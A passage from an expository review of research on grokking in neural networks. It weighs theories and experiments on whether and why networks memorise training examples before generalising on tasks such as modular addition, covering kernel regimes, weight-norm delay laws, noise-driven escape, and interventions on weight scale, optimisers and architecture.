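Another theory explains the slowness without assuming that memorisation helps build the rule. At the start of training, a wide network can often fit its examples by changing many weights slightly, which leaves its internal representations almost unchanged. In this kernel regime, the network behaves like a kernel method, an older type of algorithm that predicts the output for a new input by combining the training examples according to their similarity to it. The measure of similarity, called the kernel, is fixed before training. In feature learning, by contrast, training changes the representations, and so also changes which inputs count as similar.

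Lyu and colleagues (2024) and Kumar and colleagues (2024) attribute grokking to a late transition from the kernel regime to feature learning. Kumar and colleagues add that grokking requires a training set large enough to make generalisation possible but not so large that it is easy. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) investigated why the kernel regime fails on addition modulo p. They analysed two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs. In the simpler of their two settings, the network receives a, b and a candidate answer c, and must output p if c is right and 0 if it is wrong. There are p³ possible examples.

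They first proved that these networks can fit their training examples without leaving the kernel regime. With n training examples, a width of n/p neurons is enough, up to constant and logarithmic factors. At that width, the kernel can fit any labels, including random ones, so a perfect fit doesn't show that it has learned a rule.

The proof that such a network cannot generalise from few examples relies on a symmetry. The numbers are arbitrary symbols to the network, so shuffling them does not change how difficult the task is. A kernel chosen before training would have to work equally well for every shuffled version of the addition table, and no kernel can do that with few examples.

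In the simplest case, a kernel that treats all symbols alike depends only on whether two pairs share their first number and whether they share their second. For example, when p = 7, the right answer to 3 + 6 is 2. The most similar examples share either the first number, such as 3 + 5, or the second, such as 2 + 6. But every answer appears exactly once in each row and column of the addition table, so none of these examples has the answer 2. In effect, they only rule answers out, and many candidates remain until the training data include most of a row or column.

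The general result is a lower bound on the squared error over all possible examples. For some constant C that does not depend on p, it states that

if n < C × p³, the expected error ≥ ½ × the error of a network that always outputs 0

The same holds when the network has to choose among p answers, with p² pairs in place of p³ triples. In both settings, a network in the kernel regime needs at least a fixed share of the table, however large the table is. The theorem does not give the value of C, so we can't use it to determine whether 30% of the pairs would be too few for p = 113. It also applies only to squared error. A network can have a large squared error and still give the right answer the highest score, and Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether a similar bound holds for accuracy.

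Feature learning needs a smaller share of the table. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a network generalises if it fits its training examples while its largest weight stays small. They chose this measure because AdamW, the training algorithm in most grokking experiments, tends to limit the largest weight. With p possible answers, the number of training pairs needed grows as p^(5/3), which is a fraction p^(−1/3) of the table. That is about 21% for p = 113 and 10% for p = 1,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors that could change both figures. They also showed that such networks exist by constructing one from the Fourier solution.

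Measurements agree with the proposed order of events. In two-layer networks, the kernel barely changed until the network had fitted its training examples, then changed drastically. Simple transformers also left the kernel regime only after fitting their training examples.

In this theory, memorisation is a by-product of the kernel regime. The lower bound shows why a network in that regime fits its training examples without generalising, but it doesn't show that every network must fit them in that regime. A network that starts from small weights may leave the regime before fitting them. According to the result for feature learning, any network that fits the training examples with small enough weights will generalise, whether or not it memorised them first.

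Memorisation could still help a network leave the kernel regime. In an ordinary run, the weak pressure towards small weights dominates once the training error is close to zero, and eventually moves the network out of the regime. Fitting the examples early may therefore let this pressure take effect. But a network that leaves the regime while its training error is still high doesn't need memorisation to do so.

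### How long the weights take to shrink

If the pressure on the weights ends the plateau, it should be possible to calculate how long the plateau lasts. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive a formula for this. The preprint comes from a small research company in Hanoi and the Banking Academy of Vietnam. It assumes that after the network has fitted its training examples, their errors no longer move the weights, so weight decay alone shrinks them. If V is the squared weight norm and falls by a fraction γ at each step, then after t steps

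V = V_mem × (1 − γ)^t ≈ V_mem × e^(−γt)

where V_mem is its value at the fitting time. Generalisation comes when V has fallen to V_post, the value typical of the rule. Solving for t gives the delay:

delay ≈ (1/γ) × ln(V_mem / V_post)

The delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio, so multiplying the memorising solution's squared norm by ten adds a fixed number of steps rather than making the delay ten times longer.

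For a one-layer transformer on modular addition, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, Truong and colleagues fitted a rate of γ = 0.00141. With p = 97, the squared norm averaged 4,297 at the fitting time and 307 after generalisation. The ratio is 14.0 and its natural logarithm is 2.64, so the predicted delay is 2.64 / 0.00141, or about 1,870 steps. The measured delay was 950 steps. The table repeats the calculation for other averages in the preprint, using the preprint's fitted rate of 0.00156 for multiplication.

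| Task | V_mem | V_post | ln(V_mem / V_post) | Predicted delay | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, p = 53 | 5,366 | 188 | 3.35 | 2,380 | 2,086 |
| Addition, p = 97 | 4,297 | 307 | 2.64 | 1,870 | 950 |
| Addition, p = 127 | 3,207 | 428 | 2.01 | 1,430 | 585 |
| Multiplication, p = 97 | 9,622 | 394 | 3.20 | 2,050 | 3,320 |

For addition, the formula ranks the delays correctly but overestimates them by a factor of up to 2.4. The predictions printed in the preprint are closer, at 1,322 steps for p = 97, but they correspond to a rate of 0.002 instead of the fitted rate. The theorem allows for a constant factor, so an overestimate alone does not refute it. Multiplication is harder to reconcile with the formula, because the logarithm is only 21% larger than for addition with the same p, yet the delay is 3.5 times as long. The delay must therefore depend on more than the ratio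 of norms.

*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a second preprint from the same group, improves the predictions. It replaces V_post with a threshold that the norm crosses when test accuracy rises. The group fitted this threshold and the rate to a single setting, then predicted the delays of 26 runs with other settings. The average error was 17.7%, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. The new rate is about a third of the old one, probably in large part because the earlier preprint fitted a curve that levels off at a floor and the later one fitted a curve without a floor.

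The first preprint also derives a corollary that there can be no delay if V_mem is no larger than V_post. Weight decay can only shrink the weights, and no further shrinking is needed if the norm is already as low as the rule requires. The proof assumes that the delay comes from the time the weights take to shrink, so it rules out only delays from that cause.

Truong and colleagues checked the corollary on sparse parity. They trained two-layer networks on strings of 20, 30 or 40 digits, with five runs for each length. All 15 runs exceeded 95% accuracy on both training and test examples. On average, test accuracy passed 95% as early as training accuracy or slightly earlier, so there was no delay. The average squared norm grew from between 112 and 141 at the fitting time to between 202 and 231 at the end.

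This agrees with the corollary but is weak evidence for the mechanism behind it. According to the later preprint, the formula does not apply to sparse parity, because the weights grew and the derivation requires them to shrink. The training data were also abundant, which tends to remove the delay anyway. Merrill and colleagues observed grokking on sparse parity with 1,000 training strings, so the task itself does not prevent a delay. The networks in the 15 runs generalised with no measured memorisation phase, although they may still have contained a memorising circuit.

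One result on modular addition may contradict the corollary. With a weight decay of 2, the squared norm averaged 599 at the fitting time and 602 at the end, so on average there was no gap. Three of the ten runs still generalised, after more than 40,000 steps. If these runs fitted their training examples early, they had a long delay without a gap. But the results include only their generalisation times, so they may have fitted the examples just as late. The averages could also hide a gap in individual runs.

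Even where the formula predicts the delay well, it doesn't explain how the network builds the rule. In many networks, shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, so a network that only shrank would keep giving the same wrong answers. The weights also have to change direction. In the second preprint, Truong and colleagues therefore treat a gap between the norms as necessary but not sufficient. They also require the weights to turn far enough away from the memorised solution, by about 47° in their transformers. They support this with experiments that hold the norm fixed, but they assume that a low-norm generalising solution exists.

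### A delayed jump without memorisation

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* proposes a mechanism that involves no memorising solution at all. It uses a three-layer linear network, which can compute only weighted sums of its inputs. The data contain two features, that is, two independent patterns that link inputs to outputs. For each feature, the network's loss is

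½(s − η)² + a penalty proportional to β × s^(2/3)

where η is the strength of the feature in the data, s is the strength with which the network has learned it, and β sets the size of the penalty on large weights. The penalty rises infinitely steeply at s = 0, so the first small increase in s costs more than it gains. A network that has not learned a feature can therefore get stuck, even when learning it fully would lower the total loss. To get out, it has to cross a barrier of higher loss.

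Noise can carry it across. Training usually computes each update from a small random batch of examples, which makes the updates irregular, and occasionally a series of them pushes the network over the barrier. The theory borrows its formula for the average escape time τ from the physics of particles that escape through random motion:

ln τ = constant + ΔE / T

ΔE is the effective height of the barrier. T acts as a temperature and is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. In experiments with 50 runs at each of five learning rates, ln τ closely followed the predicted straight line (R² = 0.991).

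The experimenters chose a starting point that would produce the long delays. They first trained the network under a penalty strong enough to suppress the weaker feature, then lowered the penalty. The network took about 5,500 passes through the data to escape this trapped state, and more than 10,000 when both features had been suppressed. From ordinary random weights, the same network learned both features in about ten passes. The run with few samples, in which test error stayed above training error before both fell, also started from a trapped state. The experiments therefore show that a trapped state can cause a delay, but not that ordinary training leads to such a state.

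The preprint's conclusion that memorisation is not a necessary ingredient of grokking concerns the delayed jump, not whether generalisation requires memorisation. The experiments loosely support this conclusion, since test error fell late and abruptly in a network that could not memorise. They provide little evidence on whether generalisation requires memorisation, because a linear network can unsurprisingly learn a linear pattern without memorising. That question is open only for networks that can memorise and for rules that are hard to learn. Learning modular addition could require a memorisation phase even if delayed jumps on some other tasks do not.

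There are also reasons to doubt that noise causes the delay in the standard experiments. Varma and colleagues computed every update from the entire training set, which removes the noise from random batches, and their networks still grokked. The linear network's own run with few samples had a stated batch size of 64 but only 25 training examples, so it had no such noise either, unless the batches repeated examples at random.

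The two theories also predict different effects of the learning rate. If noise drives the escape, lowering the learning rate should lengthen the delay exponentially. In the formula based on shrinking weights, the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate. When Truong and colleagues lowered the learning rate 20-fold, from 0.002 to 0.0001, the average generalisation time rose about 120-fold, from 840 to about 100,000 steps. Inverse proportion would have predicted a 20-fold increase, and an exponential law fitted to the two highest learning rates would have predicted an increase of more than a million-fold. Neither theory matches the result well, though the noise theory was derived for a simpler training algorithm than AdamW.

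The preprint also suggests that what looks like memorisation may be partial progress, with the network having learned some features of the task but not yet others. This explanation fits tasks where test accuracy improves in stages. It is harder to apply to modular addition, where a network can answer all its training pairs correctly while doing little better than guessing on the rest. Learning part of the rule would not normally produce such a large gap between training and test accuracy.

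### Whether any theory makes memorisation a cause

Only the circuit efficiency theory treats memorisation as a competitor during training, because the memorising and generalising circuits draw on the same weight norm and reduce the same training error. In the theory of shrinking weights, the network reaches the memorised solution first and then leaves it. The delay is longer when that solution has a greater norm, so memorisation determines when the delay begins and how long it lasts. Truong and colleagues list the ability to memorise as a precondition for a delay, but networks in their parity runs generalised without a delay.

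Stored examples do not help to build the generalising circuit in any of the four theories, mostly because of what the theories leave out. The simulation by Varma and colleagues starts with a finished rule, and the formula for the delay assumes that the network can reach a low-norm rule. Mohamadi and colleagues prove what a network can do in the kernel regime and what it can do once it has fitted its examples with small weights, but they do not analyse the path between the two, where memorisation could contribute.

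To support the step hypothesis, a theory would have to describe how memorisation helps the network generalise, for example by showing that the weights that store individual examples make periodic embeddings easier to find.

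## Interventions on weight size, starting scale and the optimiser

If large weights keep a network in its memorised solution, controlling their size should shorten the plateau. The size of the starting weights should also matter, because it influences whether training begins in the kernel regime. The optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes, should matter too. Changing any of these leaves the task and the training examples the same and gives the network no part of the rule. But it affects everything the network learns, so the delay can shrink because the network generalises sooner or because it fits the training examples later.

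### Tuning the delay away

Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 how strongly the delay in generalisation depends on training settings. Their simplest model learned ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9. It represented each number as a trainable position on a line, and a decoder (the rest of the network) turned the sum of two positions into an answer. The team varied the learning rates of the positions and the decoder, as well as the decoder's weight decay. For each combination, they recorded when accuracy reached 90% on the training sums and on the held-out sums.

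They arranged the results in a phase diagram with four regions. With some settings the model never fitted its training sums (confusion). With others it fitted them but never generalised (memorisation), generalised after a long delay (grokking), or generalised with little or no delay (comprehension). A fast decoder with slow-moving positions led to memorisation, probably because the decoder learned an answer for each training sum before the positions were in order. With a very slow decoder, the model generalised only after a long time. Comprehension required the positions to change faster than the decoder, but not too much faster. When the team varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay, grokking lay between comprehension and memorisation. They concluded that grokking seems to be an undesirable result of badly tuned settings.

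That would make the memorisation phase avoidable, but the diagrams don't show that it was ever absent, because a run labelled "comprehension" can still generalise up to 1,000 steps after fitting the training data. The task has only 55 different sums, 45 of them used for training, so 90% accuracy on the rest means getting nine out of ten right. The model also adds the two positions by design, which builds in part of the rule.

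Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a transformer trained on modular addition with p = 53. In an ordinary run, the transformer answered all its training pairs correctly by step 1,000 but only about 10% of the others, and it had generalised by step 20,000. Weight decay on the decoder made it generalise much earlier. So did dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. With enough dropout, the transformer generalised in under 1,000 steps, and the team reported that grokking vanished "completely". Their definition of grokking requires a delay of 1,000 steps, which is impossible in a network that generalises before step 1,000. The experiment shows that generalisation came sooner, as the obstacle hypothesis would predict if dropout mainly hinders memorisation. But the team's description doesn't rule out a memorisation phase of a few hundred steps.

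### Holding the weight norm down

In *Omnigrok*, three of the same researchers then looked for a single quantity behind these effects. They held a network's weight norm fixed by rescaling all the weights after every training step, and searched for the lowest training loss at that norm. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is L-shaped, starting high at small norms, then falling and staying near zero. The test loss is U-shaped and low only in a middle range. At norms above that range, a network can fit its training examples perfectly and still fail on new ones. A network that starts there fits its training examples quickly, but weight decay then has to bring its norm down to the middle range before it can generalise.

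The team tested this by training one small network to imitate another from 100 examples, with the usual starting weights multiplied by a factor α. With α = 2, the network never generalised without weight decay. It generalised late with weak weight decay and sooner with strong weight decay, in a time inversely proportional to the strength. The time it took to fit the training examples was the same at every strength. With α = 0.5, the network generalised quickly with or without weight decay.

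A large starting norm can also create a memorisation phase on tasks that normally have none. One network in *Omnigrok* learned to predict a property of molecules from 200 examples. With starting weights three times the usual size, its test loss did not drop sharply until around step 10,000. With the usual weights, there was no grokking. Neither run used weight decay, so only the starting scale differed. On film reviews, a network with α = 6 fitted its training set within 100 steps and began to generalise at around step 1,000, whereas a network with the usual scale generalised early. This second comparison is less clean because only the network with large weights had weight decay. Under normal settings, the networks generalise on both tasks without a memorisation phase, so the phase is not required for generalising on them.

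In modular addition, by contrast, networks memorise first even with the usual starting weights. *Omnigrok* attributes this to the right norm for the decoder depending on the embeddings. The number of cases the decoder has to tell apart grows with p² while the embeddings are random, but only with p once they are ordered. A starting norm that suits random embeddings is therefore too large for ordered ones.

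The team then intervened on a one-layer transformer with p = 113. In an ordinary run, its weight norm rose while it fitted the training pairs, then fell below its starting value as it generalised. When they started the transformer at 0.8 times the usual norm and held it there, training and test accuracy rose together. *Omnigrok* describes the delay before generalisation as "largely" eliminated. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) write in *Let Me Grok for You* that constraining the norm this way can speed up generalisation but makes training unstable and still leaves a phase transition. The memorisation phase therefore became much shorter but may not have disappeared.

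This would be strong evidence against the step hypothesis if the constraint had stopped the transformer from memorising. Training the same transformer on random labels under the same constraint would test that, because it could fit them only by memorising. A small norm alone doesn't rule out memorisation. In a later experiment with p = 31, a network held 15% below the norm at which it usually generalised still answered its training pairs correctly, while its accuracy on other pairs rose only slowly.

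### Starting from smaller weights

Starting a network with very small weights might also prevent early memorisation. Its outputs are then close to zero, so its weights have to grow a lot before it can fit anything. Mohamadi and colleagues reasoned that this growth would take the network out of the kernel regime before it had fitted its training examples, so it would already be learning features when it began to answer them correctly.

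They tested this on the two-layer networks from their theory. In the simpler setting, where the input includes a candidate answer c, the network trained on about 11% of all possible triples for p = 47. As the starting scale decreased, the gap between training and test accuracy shrank and finally closed. The same happened when the network had to choose among p answers.

But both accuracies rose more slowly with smaller starting weights, and Mohamadi and colleagues note that the networks took longer to generalise fully. The gap closed because fitting time increased by more than generalisation time did.

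The networks generalised without a measurable memorisation phase, so the phase does not seem to be necessary on this task. This is some of the best such evidence from changing the weights alone, although matching accuracy curves can't rule out a memorising circuit in the networks. The networks also generalised later, as the weaker form of the step hypothesis predicts, whereas the obstacle hypothesis predicts earlier generalisation. This delay is harder to interpret, because small weights slow down all learning in such a network and so could cause it whether or not memorisation helps. The network's output is a product of three weights (two from squaring the first layer and one from the second), so starting at a tenth of the usual scale makes the output 1,000 times smaller and its response to a small weight change 100 times smaller.

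Xu and colleagues found that the delay can persist even when the starting scale is carefully tuned. They trained a three-layer network on a quarter of the pairs for p = 113. They tested all 525 combinations of 15 starting scales (from 0.1 to 1.5 times the default), five learning rates and seven strengths of weight decay. With the best combination, which had a starting scale of 0.2 times the default, the network still memorised first and generalised after a sharp transition.

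This result and that of Mohamadi and colleagues can both be true, because "best" here meant the first to reach 90% accuracy on held-out pairs. Smaller starting weights may remove the delay by postponing both fitting and generalisation, in which case this criterion would rule out the settings that have no delay. Together, the results suggest that shrinking the starting weights to remove the memorisation phase is not the fastest way to generalise.

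Xu and colleagues also doubt that the kernel regime is the whole explanation. They measured how the kernel changed with four encodings of the input numbers. The changes were similar, although two encodings produced a sharp, delayed transition and the other two produced steady progress.

Experiments with larger starting weights also show that scale affects the delay. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) trained a two-layer network on half the pairs for p = 53 and found that the delay grew almost linearly with the starting scale. The formula based on shrinking weights would instead predict logarithmic growth if the starting norm largely determined the norm at the fitting time.

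Another experiment by Salah and Yevick shows that a shorter delay does not always mean earlier generalisation. Starting weights are normally spread around zero. When they used only positive weights, drawn from between 0.4 and 0.8, the delay became shorter, but both training and test accuracy rose later than usual. With starting weights between 1.6 and 2, test accuracy was much lower.

### Clamping the norm after fitting

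The experiments described so far change the norm from the start of training, which affects fitting as well as generalisation. Truong, Doan and colleagues, the Hanoi group behind the delay formula, separated the two effects in a June 2026 preprint, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They let a network fit its training pairs in the ordinary way and only then clamped its norm. (The abstract describes the clamp as acting throughout training, but in the description of the experiment it starts after fitting.) All versions of a run had the same starting weights, training pairs and early training, so they had the same fitting time. Any difference in the delay therefore came from the generalisation time.

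They first measured the weight norm at which networks generalise without intervention. For a two-layer network with p = 59, it was between 54.8 and 56.4 whether the network trained on 30% or 65% of the pairs. With stronger weight decay, it was about 49 and hardly changed when the learning rate rose tenfold, although the time taken to generalise changed sevenfold. This looks like a threshold that the norm has to reach before the network can generalise.

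To test this with the clamp, the group rescaled all the weights after each training step so that the norm stayed at a chosen multiple ρ of its usual value at generalisation. A multiple of 1.15, for example, kept the norm 15% above that value. The group ran each setting from 16 random starting points and repeated the experiment with an attention model, a small relative of the transformer. The table gives the median generalisation times in steps, all at the same learning rate for the two-layer network.

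| Norm held at | Two-layer network | Attention model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 × usual | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 × usual | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 × usual | 13,426 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 × usual | median not reported | 99,920 |
| 1.30 × usual | 27,925 | not tested |

The networks generalised at every norm in the table, so the usual norm is not a threshold. But the higher the norm, the longer they took. For the two-layer network, the times approximately follow

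generalisation time ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

so a norm 10% higher multiplies the time by e^0.75, or about 2.1. The group found nearly the same exponent for p = 41, 53, 59 and 71. In the attention model the exponent was about 15, which means that a norm 10% higher makes generalisation between four and five times slower. The growth levels off at the top of the range. At 1.30 times the usual norm, the two-layer network took about 30% less time than the formula predicts.

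Earlier experiments with a fixed weight norm seemed to show that a network cannot generalise if its norm stays too high. The group now attributes this result to stopping the runs too early. At 1.30 times the usual norm and the lowest learning rate, no run generalised within 20,000 steps, but most did within 30,000. Networks that seem never to generalise after other interventions might also do so with longer training.

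When the Hanoi group rescaled the weights once and then let training continue normally, the generalisation time stayed within about 15% of its usual value, because the norm soon returned to its ordinary course. Starting with a low norm also made no lasting difference. These results are compatible with the small-weight experiments. Those of Mohamadi and colleagues used plain gradient descent with very weak regularisation, whereas the Hanoi group used AdamW with strong weight decay, which pulls the norm towards the same range from different starting points. Small starting weights can remove the delay only if their effects last until the network has fitted its training examples.

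According to the corollary, there can be no delay without a gap between the norms. The clamp removes the gap by holding the norm constant, so the formula gives a delay of zero. Yet the two-layer network clamped at its usual norm still needed about 4,000 steps. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only the time the weights take to shrink. The clamp prevents shrinking, so the remaining delay must have another cause, most likely the time the weights take to turn towards the rule.

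The network held at its usual norm generalised about as late as one whose norm was free to change. If shrinking weights were the main reason for the plateau, moving the network to the right norm soon after it fitted the training data should have made it generalise much sooner. The weight norm seems to determine how fast the network finds the rule, but reaching a particular norm is not enough for it to generalise.

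Even the speed-up at low norms may not be specific to clamping. Truong and colleagues compared the clamped networks with freely trained ones that had stronger weight decay, and the two took about the same time to generalise when their norms at generalisation matched. The benefit of a low norm was therefore indistinguishable from that of stronger regularisation. The slowdown at high norms is more distinctive, because no strength of weight decay they tried held the network at such a high norm.

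The experiment's main limitation as a test of necessity is that every network had already memorised its training pairs when the clamp began, so it could not test whether memorisation can be skipped. It supports the idea that something about the memorised state slows down the learning of the rule. But the group could make the slowdown stronger or weaker by scaling the same weights, so the obstacle may be the size of the memorised solution more than memorisation itself.

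### When correct answers leave nothing to learn

Large weights could slow learning by making a network too confident. In a network without normalisation, scaling up all the weights widens the lead of the highest-scoring answer. The usual training loss uses softmax to turn the scores into probabilities, and each example influences the weights in proportion to how far these probabilities are from the truth. This error falls roughly exponentially as the right answer's lead grows. With two candidate answers, a lead of 5 leaves an error of about 0.7%, and a lead of 10 leaves about 0.005%. This may be one reason for the exponential slowdown under the clamp, which Truong and colleagues leave unexplained. However, AdamW partly compensates for small errors by rescaling its updates.

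Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that learning can stop altogether because computers store numbers with limited precision. Softmax adds up the exponentials of all the scores. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the right answer's score leads by about 17, a single competitor's contribution is too small to change the sum, so the loss on that example rounds to zero and the pressure to raise the right answer's score disappears. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

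Prieto and colleagues traced the collapse to the growth of a network's scores after it has fitted its training examples. At that point, the network can still reduce the loss without changing any answer by making all its scores larger, and they report that the weight updates point mostly in this direction. Weight decay counteracts this growth, but without it the scores can increase until learning stops. This would explain why many networks trained without weight decay never generalise, even with perfect training accuracy.

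Their first remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

Suppose the right answer has a score of 20 and the wrong one a score of 0. Softmax gives the wrong answer a probability of about two in a billion, which is lost to rounding. StableMax gives it 1/(21 + 1), or about 4.5%, so the example continues to influence the weights. With StableMax, networks grokked without weight decay or other regularisation, but they still fitted their training examples long before they generalised, so StableMax did not remove the memorisation phase.

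The second remedy changes the optimiser. Before each update, it removes the part that would only lengthen the weight vector. If the weights are w and the gradient is g, the optimiser uses

g − (g·w / w·w) × w

For example, if w = (3, 4) and g = (2, 1), the part of g along w is (1.2, 1.6), and the optimiser uses the remainder, (0.8, −0.6). The remainder is perpendicular to w, so a small step changes the direction of the weights but leaves their norm almost unchanged. Networks trained with these perpendicular gradients generalised quickly, without weight decay.

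That result fits a specific form of the obstacle hypothesis, in which growing confidence in answers the network already has slows generalisation. The network can still fit its training examples, but it can no longer reduce the loss afterwards by enlarging its weights, and it learns the rule sooner. Neither remedy prevents memorisation, however, because a network can store its training examples by changing the direction of its weights as well as their size. A short generalisation time alone therefore doesn't show that the network skipped memorisation.

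Other changes to the optimiser speed up the transition to generalisation without removing the memorisation phase before it. Grokfast, a gradient filter by Lee and colleagues, amplifies the part of the gradient that changes slowly from step to step, on the assumption that this part drives generalisation. When Xu and colleagues applied it to a two-layer transformer on modular addition, test accuracy reached 95% only 1,119 epochs (passes through the training data) after training accuracy did.

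### Whether the norm is the cause

The clamp experiment shows that the norm can change the generalisation time, but researchers disagree about why and how far the result extends. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), Lyle and colleagues attribute the transition to the effective learning rate, which is the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. An update of a given size rotates a large weight vector less than a small one, so large weights slow learning even if the norm has no other effect.

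The clamp results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Raising the norm by 15% reduces the angle of each step by about 13%, yet it more than tripled the time to generalise. Raising the learning rate eightfold at the usual norm, which should raise the effective learning rate by about as much, shortened that time only from 4,077 to 1,256 steps. The norm must therefore have acted mainly through something else, such as the network's confidence.

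There is also evidence that networks can grok without any fall in the norm. Truong and colleagues cite Golechha (2024), who observed grokking on digit images and film reviews without weight decay, while the norm increased. Golechha concluded that the norm is correlated with grokking but does not cause it. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, induced grokking by favouring properties other than a small norm, such as weights that are mostly zero. The norm often grew while their networks generalised. They also found that making a network deeper could produce grokking without explicit regularisation.

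These results show that grokking doesn't always require a falling norm. They are compatible with the clamp experiment, which shows that the norm affects the timing on one kind of task. Even on modular addition, though, the norm isn't a complete explanation. Manir and Rupa compared networks with two types of neuron and found that both generalised at the same average weight size, although the delay was 6.9 times as long for one type as for the other.

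Truong and colleagues now limit their claim to networks in which the weight norm determines the size of the outputs. Many transformers contain layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network and so cancels much of the effect of larger weights. In an attention model with layer normalisation, clamping individual groups of weights changed the generalisation time by at most a factor of two, with little difference between groups. When they removed the normalisation, the strong exponential effect appeared.

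The effect was also less distinctive on sparse parity. At a given strength of weight decay, the norm at generalisation changed by only about 3% when the learning rate varied fourfold, much as on modular addition, but the norm did depend on the amount of training data. Holding the norm high had the same effect as weakening the weight decay, so the clamp produced no slow, high-norm state that ordinary training could not reach. The group suggests, but has not tested, that sparse parity may have generalising solutions at many norms, whereas the Fourier solution is limited to a narrower range.

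## Interventions on architecture

Changing a network's design can go further than rescaling its weights, because it can remove one of the network's ways of fitting its training examples from the start of training. In the March 2026 preprint, Yildirim, an independent researcher, claims that two such changes each remove the memorisation phase on modular addition. Because the Fourier solution was already known, Yildirim could look for freedoms that a transformer has but this solution doesn't need. There seemed to be two: varying the length of the vectors inside the network, and weighting some inputs more heavily than others.

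### Vectors of fixed length

The transformer receives three symbols, a, b and an equals sign, and represents each as a vector of 128 numbers. An attention layer mixes information between the three positions, and a small two-layer network then transforms the result. Each adds its output to the running vector, so the vector can change in length as well as direction. Most transformers normalise the vector before each layer with LayerNorm or the simpler RMSNorm. Both include learned scaling factors, so the network can still adjust the vector's length.

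Yildirim replaced them with a stricter operation, which divides the vector by its own length before each layer and after each addition. All the network's internal vectors then lie on a sphere of radius 1. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so the network can no longer use the difference in their lengths.

The spherical networks trained stably only when their outputs had a limit too. Normally, the score of a candidate answer depends partly on how long the vectors are. In the spherical network it depends only on the angle between the network's final vector and the vector for that answer:

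score = 10 × cosine of the angle

Suppose the right answer has a cosine of 1 and the other 112 answers have a cosine of 0. Softmax then gives the right answer a probability of e^10 / (e^10 + 112), or 99.5%. The remaining 0.5% is far too large to round to zero, so this limit protects the network from softmax collapse.

The networks trained on 30% of the pairs for p = 113, about 3,830 examples. Each training step used all of them, so an epoch is a single step. Yildirim ran each setting from ten random starting points at two learning rates. The table gives the mean generalisation time in epochs, with the fastest and slowest runs in brackets.

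| Network | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 54,160 (32,800–71,600) | 7,800 (6,000–9,400) |
| RMSNorm | 51,240 (38,800–74,600) | 7,300 (6,000–9,200) |
| Sphere, weight decay 1 | 2,400 (1,800–3,000) | 1,560 (600–3,000) |
| Sphere, no weight decay | 2,480 (1,800–3,200) | 820 (600–1,200) |

Every run generalised, and at both learning rates the slowest spherical network did so sooner than the fastest ordinary one. Without weight decay, the spherical networks generalised about 22 times as fast as those with LayerNorm at the low learning rate and 9.5 times as fast at the higher one. Much of the larger ratio comes from how slowly the ordinary networks learn at the low rate. Raising the learning rate sixfold sped them up about sevenfold, but sped up the spherical networks only threefold.

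This speed-up seems to depend on the fixed length of the internal vectors, not just on the limit on the outputs. A LayerNorm network whose answer vectors Yildirim had fixed at length 1 still went through a long memorisation phase. On multiplication modulo 113, all networks, including the ordinary ones, had bounded outputs, and Yildirim reports that training and test accuracy again rose together on the sphere.

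The spherical networks also generalised without weight decay, which Nanda and colleagues' transformers never did without some other regularisation. Yildirim links this to the norm-separation law, arguing that the sphere removes the gap in weight norm that causes the delay. But the sphere fixes the length of the internal vectors and leaves most of the weights free to grow. The law's derivation also assumes that weight decay shrinks the weights, so it doesn't apply to the spherical networks trained without it.

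### Whether the sphere learns the same rule

A network that generalises this quickly might have found a different rule. To check, Yildirim measured how well the waves of the Fourier solution explain the activity picked up by the weights that connect the middle layer to the answer scores. Without weight decay, the waves explained about 63% of the variation in one set of directions and 48% in the other, but with weight decay they explained at most about 29%.

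Yildirim concludes that the spherical networks still use Fourier circuits. The measurements support this for the networks without weight decay, although between a third and a half of the variation remains unexplained and could come from a memorising circuit, further frequencies or harmless noise. The evidence is weaker for the networks with weight decay, which also reached 100% test accuracy. They may use the Fourier solution in a less regular form.

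Yildirim suggests that the low figure with weight decay reflects unstable training. On the sphere, shrinking the embeddings doesn't change the network's output, because the next step restores the vectors to length 1, but it gradually raises the effective learning rate. This would also explain why generalisation times varied more with weight decay at the higher learning rate.

### A task on which the sphere only memorises

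The sphere could have removed the plateau simply by making memorisation impossible or by making any task easier to learn. Yildirim tested both possibilities on permutations of five objects. Composing two permutations means carrying out one after the other, and the order matters. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two letters and then the last two gives BCA, but making the same swaps in reverse order gives CAB.

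Five objects have 120 permutations, which form 14,400 ordered pairs. The networks trained on 4,320 of these pairs. No network learned the task within 100,000 epochs at the two earlier learning rates, so Yildirim raised the rate to 0.001.

| Network | Runs that generalised | Mean generalisation time (epochs) |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 8 of 10 | 39,900 |
| RMSNorm | 8 of 10 | 38,250 |
| Sphere, weight decay 1 | 0 of 10 | – |
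| Sphere, no weight decay | 0 of 10 | – |

The spherical networks reached 100% training accuracy while test accuracy stayed near chance, so they must have stored the answers to 4,320 training pairs, each with 120 possible answers. The addition task had fewer training pairs and slightly fewer possible answers, so the networks almost certainly had the capacity to memorise it too. An inability to memorise therefore can't explain their behaviour on addition.

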